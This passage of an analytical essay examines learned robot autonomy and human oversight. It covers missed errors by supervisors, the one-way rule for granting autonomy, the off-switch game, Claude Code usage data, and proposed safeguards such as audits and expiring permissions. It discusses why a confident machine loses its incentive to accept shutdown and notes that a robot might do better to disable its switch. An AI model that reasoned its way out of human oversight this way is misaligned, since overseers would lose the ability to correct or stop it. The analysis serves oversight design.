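A more direct remedy is for the robot to record outcomes as well as approvals. In the first example, it would then have 40 recorded failures and 10 overrides after 1,000 attempts. Its true failure rate in those attempts would be between 4 per cent, if every override was unnecessary, and 5 per cent, if every override prevented a failure. The problem would also show up early, because the chance of 100 attempts passing without a recorded failure is less than 2 per cent.

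Rigter and colleagues tested learning from outcomes on a real robot, although it had no supervised level. Outcomes are useful only if the robot can recognize them. A robot can easily detect that it is stuck in a doorway, but a car may not detect that a cyclist had to brake. Rare failures, which are often the worst, also take a long time to appear in outcome records.

Designers could also measure d with seeded tests like Anthropic's. If a supervisor catches 4 of 20 planted errors and makes no unnecessary overrides, the robot can divide its override rate of 1 per cent by 0.2 to estimate a true failure rate of 5 per cent. With only 20 tests, though, the 95 per cent confidence interval for d runs from about 6 to 44 per cent, so the failure rate could be from about 2 to 17 per cent.

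Anthropic used its test with planted errors to assess reviewers, not to correct what a machine had learned from them. Nobody can safely stage such errors in traffic, but a company could use a driving simulator or mix recorded scenes into a remote assistant's queue. Staff who know that some requests are tests will probably pay more attention, which would itself be useful.

Another approach is to model how reliable each person's feedback is. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested this only with a simulated expert. Genua and colleagues estimated the abilities of real people, but they did so from the results of each person's work, so their method also depends on outcome records.

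A system with several supervisors can look at where they disagree. If two people each miss 80 per cent of failures, and their errors are independent, 64 per cent of failures will get past both of them, and 51 per cent would get past three such people. But their errors are unlikely to be independent. People who look at the same camera image will tend to overlook the same cyclist, and when none of them objects, their agreement will make the lack of objections seem more trustworthy than it is.

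A car could also leave silence out of its records when the driver is not watching. Cars with partial automation already check for attention, and Nordhoff's interviewees described Tesla's systems switching themselves off when they detected too little attention. Such a check would have excluded the time the Uber driver spent on her phone, if the monitoring worked. But some Tesla users have manipulated the steering wheel to appear attentive, and a driver who is thinking about something else may still be looking at the road. None of the competence-aware experiments included an attention check, and all of their tests of learning used simulated people who made random errors but otherwise always paid attention.

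### When the human knows more than the robot

Basich and colleagues have a good reason to give human judgement so much authority, since a person may see a danger that the robot's sensors miss, such as black ice. A robot that relied only on its own record of successes might keep crossing the ice until it slipped, so outcome records cannot replace human restrictions.

This argument is much stronger for refusals than for approvals. A person who refuses because of ice gives the robot information it lacks. The robot learns something similar from an approval only if the person looked for ice, and it cannot tell whether they did.

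The two errors also differ in cost. In the earlier example, an unnecessary handover wastes at most 10 units, while each unsupervised attempt has an expected cost of 50. Designers could therefore let a refusal take effect at once but require more than approval before the robot acts alone, such as a record of good outcomes from attempts that an attentive driver supervised. A nervous supervisor could still hold back a capable robot, but in this example that mistake has the lower cost.

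How much a person can add also depends on where they are. A driver may feel the tyres slip, and someone walking beside a delivery robot can see the ice on the pavement. A remote assistant relies largely on the vehicle's cameras and sensors, so fog that hides an obstacle from the car will often hide it from the assistant too. As the school bus case showed, a remote assistant can also be wrong about something that is obvious to people at the scene.

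## Does learned autonomy weaken human oversight as the robot grows more confident?

A mistaken approval does the most harm when the robot stops getting feedback that could correct it. A competence-aware robot gets less feedback as it learns, because the learning is meant to reduce its need for help. By the end of the repeated delivery that Basich and colleagues simulated in 2020, seven in eight of the robot's actions were unsupervised and produced no feedback.

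This is a success if every permission to act alone is right. But suppose a hedge grows at an intersection that a car is allowed to cross alone, and it hides cyclists, so that an attentive driver would now override one crossing in ten. If a driver still supervised the car, the chance of 50 crossings without an override would be about 0.5 per cent. Without supervision, the car could cross thousands of times and never get an override to show that it should no longer cross alone.

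The car could not discover the missing feature either, even if its sensors recorded the poor visibility, because the refinement method looks for features that explain unpredictable feedback and unsupervised crossings produce no feedback.

### A gate that opens in one direction

When the car asks to use a new level l* for an action a in a state s, and the human approves, the published rule changes the autonomy profile as follows:

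$$\kappa(s,a)\leftarrow\kappa(s,a)\cup\{l^*\}$$

No step removes a level of autonomy from the profile. Some of the profile's limits are provisional, but Basich and colleagues define only one procedure for changing them, and it loosens them.

The model has some protection against runaway autonomy because a person must grant each new level and designers can make some limits permanent. But the published rule for requests treats permanent and provisional limits the same, so designers would have to stop the car from sending requests to lift permanent ones.

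The planner may also choose a lower level than the highest one it has permission to use, but in practice it would seldom have a reason to. For a manoeuvre that always succeeds in the car's model, with the Amherst costs and a penalty of 10 for an override at either level, the human costs are 1 + 10p₂ under supervision and 10p₃ without it, where p₂ and p₃ are the chances of an override in each case. The planner returns to supervision only if p₃ exceeds p₂ by more than 0.1, which is unlikely because someone who does not have to watch the road would probably not override the car more often than someone who does.

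Designers could add a way to withdraw permissions without losing the proof of level-safety. The proof requires the car's permitted levels to stay within the set that the human would ever allow, and removing a level cannot break this condition. The car would have to keep human control as an option, or it might get stuck. It would also act below its competence whenever it lost a level it should have had.

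The proof arguably needs a way to withdraw autonomy more than it needs the one-way rule. It assumes that the set of levels the human would allow never changes. If a driver has a near miss and decides that the car should no longer overtake alone, the set of allowed levels shrinks but the car's profile stays the same. The system is then no longer level-safe, even though it has followed the rule.

### What a robot gains by asking

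One argument in AI safety is that confidence may remove a machine's reason to accept oversight. A machine with almost any goal has some reason to keep people from switching it off, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine would let people switch it off.

The game has one human and one robot. The robot wants to do what is best for the human but does not know exactly how good its planned action would be. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. The action is worth U to the human, where U may be negative, and switching off is worth 0.

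Suppose the human knows U and always decides correctly. The action then goes ahead only when U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of U or 0, whichever is larger. Without the human, the robot would have to choose between acting and switching off on the basis of the average value of U. The gain from waiting is therefore

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

This is never negative, so a robot with a perfectly rational human never loses by waiting. But the gain shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

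$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]=\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma)+\sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma)$$

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the first term is 0.69 and the second is 0.70. Together they come to about 1.40, compared with 1 for acting at once, so waiting gains 0.40. The table repeats the calculation for robots that are more certain.

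| Standard deviation of U | Chance that the action is harmful | Gain from waiting | Human error rate that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 | 22% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 | 0.4% |

The last column replaces the perfect human with one who makes the wrong decision at a fixed rate, whatever is at stake. The most uncertain robot in the table still gains by waiting for a human who is wrong one time in five. The most confident one gains by waiting only if the human is wrong less than about once in 240 decisions. A completely certain robot gains nothing by waiting even for a perfect human, and any human error rate above zero makes waiting worse than acting alone.

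Weaker human oversight may be right as a robot grows more confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. But the robot judges whether it needs oversight from its own estimate of how certain it should be. If it puts the standard deviation at 0.5 when the true figure is 2, it undervalues human oversight by a factor of more than 90.

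The game also has no penalty for asking, unlike a competence-aware system, which penalizes each request. If the game had a penalty of 0.1 per request, the robot in the middle row would act alone, even though about one in six of its actions would be harmful.

### Why a competence-aware planner never had this reason to ask

In their own treatment of human error, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake. For a normal distribution, the gain from waiting is then

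$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with the value of the action, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of a human whose decisions depend on whether the action is good. The second is what the robot would lose if the human's decisions were random.

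The competence-aware planner models a human's response as a random draw, with probabilities that vary between states but are fixed within each one. It treats a refusal as a penalty and a delay, not as evidence that the manoeuvre would have gone badly. The first term is therefore zero. The planner can still value a person who drives better than the car, but it gains nothing from their judgement of its plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that models the human this way never expects to do better by waiting than by choosing for itself.

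A competence-aware car asks for approval mainly because its autonomy profile rules out options with less human involvement, so the off-switch argument does not describe how the car loses its caution. The advantage of this hard limit is that, unlike an incentive to wait, it does not weaken as the car becomes more confident. But once a person lifts the limit, the planner has no uncertainty of its own to keep the car cautious.

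In both models, the value of another human response falls towards zero as the machine learns, which Basich and colleagues treat as the desired result.

### Can designers keep a robot uncertain?

Making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants makes it more willing to wait, but also less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this in a version of the game in which the robot gets a noisy estimate of the customer's preferences. The robot was most valuable to the customer when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty lowered that value more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from, which suggests that this kind of caution reduces usefulness more in complex tasks.

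The original off-switch game covers a single decision, and the human is the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might do better to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the problem as a game of incomplete information, in which only the human knows what the action is worth. It therefore still assumes that the human knows more than the robot. For a car, this is the most important assumption, because the supervisor may know no more than the machine does.

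Some newer methods for choosing between acting and asking rely less on the robot's own confidence. In the method of Plaut and colleagues (2025), the agent asks again when it meets an unfamiliar state, however rarely it has been asking. Yuan and colleagues (2026) recalibrate their robot's test for asking after the robot learns. Both methods determine the need to ask by a comparison with outside evidence, which a competence-aware car does not make once it has earned unsupervised autonomy.

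Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) adds evidence from ordinary use. It analyses millions of interactions, including sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of the stops, asked about a vague request in 13 per cent, and requested approval in only 11 per cent. Many of the questions were therefore about what the user wanted, and uncertainty of that kind makes waiting worthwhile in the off-switch game.

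Anthropic trains the agent to ask such questions, so the pattern does not show that capable systems will ask without that training. The company also acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments. Still, the data are evidence that a more capable agent does not have to ask less, at least while people also give it harder work.

### How people loosen control with experience

The same study puts numbers on the shift from approvals to interruptions mentioned earlier. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically in about 20 per cent of their sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 per cent of turns among users with about 10 sessions to around 9 per cent among more experienced users. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.)

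Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed how they oversee rather than given up oversight. The technology news site The Decoder was less impressed, noting that these users do not intervene much more often.

Interruptions per turn may also overstate how much people intervene. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026), a later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that one message set off about 5 actions when the user was a novice at the task and about 12 when the user was an expert. If new and experienced users differed in the same way, new users' 5 interruptions per 100 turns would equal one per 100 actions, and experienced users' 9 would equal about one per 130, a slight decrease. This is only a rough check, because expertise at a task is not the same as experience with the product.

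Other explanations fit the rise in automatic approval. The product asked for approval by default, so some users were simply changing a setting they disliked. People who complete 750 sessions within a few months may also have been more trusting from the start.

More autonomy may also be justified. When Anthropic's own staff used the agent, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The company argues that its models could handle more autonomy than people currently give them. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells the models, but competence-aware systems are also designed to remove help that a robot does not need.

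For robots, the study supports only part of the progression between levels. The shift from approving actions to interrupting them corresponds to the shift from verified to supervised autonomy, where a person still watches. At the unsupervised level, nobody may be there to interrupt the robot. Coding mistakes are also easier to undo than a robot's. Anthropic classified only 0.8 per cent of agent actions on its public API as irreversible, whereas a car's mistake in the oncoming lane may be impossible to undo.

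### Does the supervisor lose the necessary skill?

A person who intervenes less often may become worse at it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic version of this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch and take over when something goes wrong. Taking over takes unusual skill because the situation is abnormal, but the operator has had little recent practice, and gets less as the automation becomes more reliable.

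In a competence-aware car, this loss is uneven, because the driver keeps practising the manoeuvres the car hands over and stops practising those it carries out alone. If the car is wrongly allowed to carry out a manoeuvre alone, the driver will be out of practice when they need to take it over.

The planner could make the decline worse. In the earlier overtaking example, human control had a cost of 11 and supervision 6.7, assuming the driver always gets past the obstruction. If the driver's success rate falls to 80 per cent, those costs rise to 13.75 and about 7.1, while the cost of unsupervised driving stays at 2. As the driver gets worse, the cost advantage of leaving them out grows, and they then get even less practice. The model assumes that the human's driving stays the same, so nothing in it would counteract this.

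Anthropic's analysis of expertise supports one premise of Bainbridge's argument, that supervision takes skill. When sessions ran into trouble, novices reached success verifiable from the transcript in 4 per cent of them, compared with 15 per cent for experts. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19 per cent of their troubled sessions, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. A language model rated both the users' expertise and the results, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

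Other results from the analysis are more reassuring. In troubled sessions, novices achieved at least partial success 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for everyone from intermediate users to experts. A supervisor may therefore need only a working knowledge of the task. Across all sessions, people outside software occupations did almost as well as those within them, with verified success rates of 26 and 30 per cent. Understanding the problem mattered more than being able to write the code. If that holds more widely, people could lose some of the skill that a machine replaces and still supervise it well.

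This probably holds less well for driving, because a programmer can stop the agent and think, while a driver who takes over has to steer within seconds. The analysis also compares sessions rather than following individuals over several years, so it cannot show whether anyone's skill declined.

Bainbridge suggested regular periods of manual control or, failing that, practice in a simulator. With the Amherst costs, handing over one turn in 20 for practice would cost an average of 0.5 units per turn. Designers would have to require this practice, because the planner's cost function gives no value to the driver's skill and the planner would never schedule it by itself.

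### Safeguards on permissions

Anthropic argues against requiring human approval of every action, which it says adds friction without necessarily adding safety. It prefers to ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene. That is a sensible test, and a car at the unsupervised level can fail it. Each of the safeguards below would restore some oversight without requiring a human to approve every action.

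Random audits could temporarily exclude unsupervised autonomy from the autonomy profile for some randomly chosen manoeuvres, so that the car acts under supervision and gets feedback again. The rule would have to come from outside the planner, because the planner treats supervision of an approved manoeuvre as wasted effort. The table shows what audits would achieve after a change that would lead an attentive supervisor to override one manoeuvre in ten.

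| Share audited | Average manoeuvres until the first override | Human cost per 1,000 manoeuvres without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | No override | 0 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 5% | 200 | 50 |
| 20% | 50 | 200 |

A private car that makes a certain turn twice a day would need about 100 days to reach 200 turns. A hundred cars that shared their records would need one day, so audits suit fleets much better than individual owners. A supervisor who catches only one failure in five would make every delay five times as long. None of the competence-aware experiments described earlier included audits, so the case for them rests on calculations like these.

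A collision, a complaint or an override during an audit could return the car to supervised autonomy for that manoeuvre until it had built up a new record. This would be the most direct way to fix the problem that the car never loses autonomy once it has gained it, and the safety proof would still hold. But if a manoeuvre fails once in 1,000 attempts, the first incident comes after 1,000 attempts on average, and the car has to recognize it as an incident. Withdrawing autonomy after an incident therefore does more to limit repeated harm than to prevent the first accident.

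Claude Code has a comparable rule. An automated check normally replaces human approval, but Claude Code returns to manual approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. Anthropic reports that the automated check did as well as or better than manual review on every measure it tested, but that comparison does not isolate the effect of returning to manual approval.

If permissions expired after a month, the car would have to ask again, and no mistaken permission could last indefinitely without review. How much this helps depends on how carefully people review renewals. If they caught a bad permission 13.6 per cent of the time, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, it would last more than seven months on average. At the roughly 60 per cent that Yan's participants managed, it would last less than two.

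Frequent renewals could also make people less careful. The truck problem alone has 150 combinations of state and action, so renewing permission for each one monthly would mean about five questions a day. Designers would have to group similar situations, or let permissions lapse only after an event such as a software update. Neither Basich and colleagues nor Anthropic reports testing expiring permissions, and the low refusal rates in coding suggest that expiry would do little by itself.

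In the published model, the same human authority gives the feedback that the car learns from and answers its requests for more autonomy, so a failure that this person overlooks distorts both the feedback and the decisions about autonomy. A fleet could instead let any supervisor lower a car's level of autonomy but require a separate person or system to approve raising it.

This safeguard has the most direct evidence, though that evidence comes from software. Anthropic's automated check blocked over six times as many dangerous commands as the human testers did. The test covered single commands, and a standing permission may be harder to judge. By making the check the default, Anthropic in effect took over some permission decisions from many of its users, although enterprise customers still had to switch it on, according to the software blog Hyrax.

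A separate reviewer helps only if they have information beyond the car's record of approvals and overrides, because that record doesn't show the failures that the supervisor missed. They would need crash reports, sensor recordings or the results of random audits.
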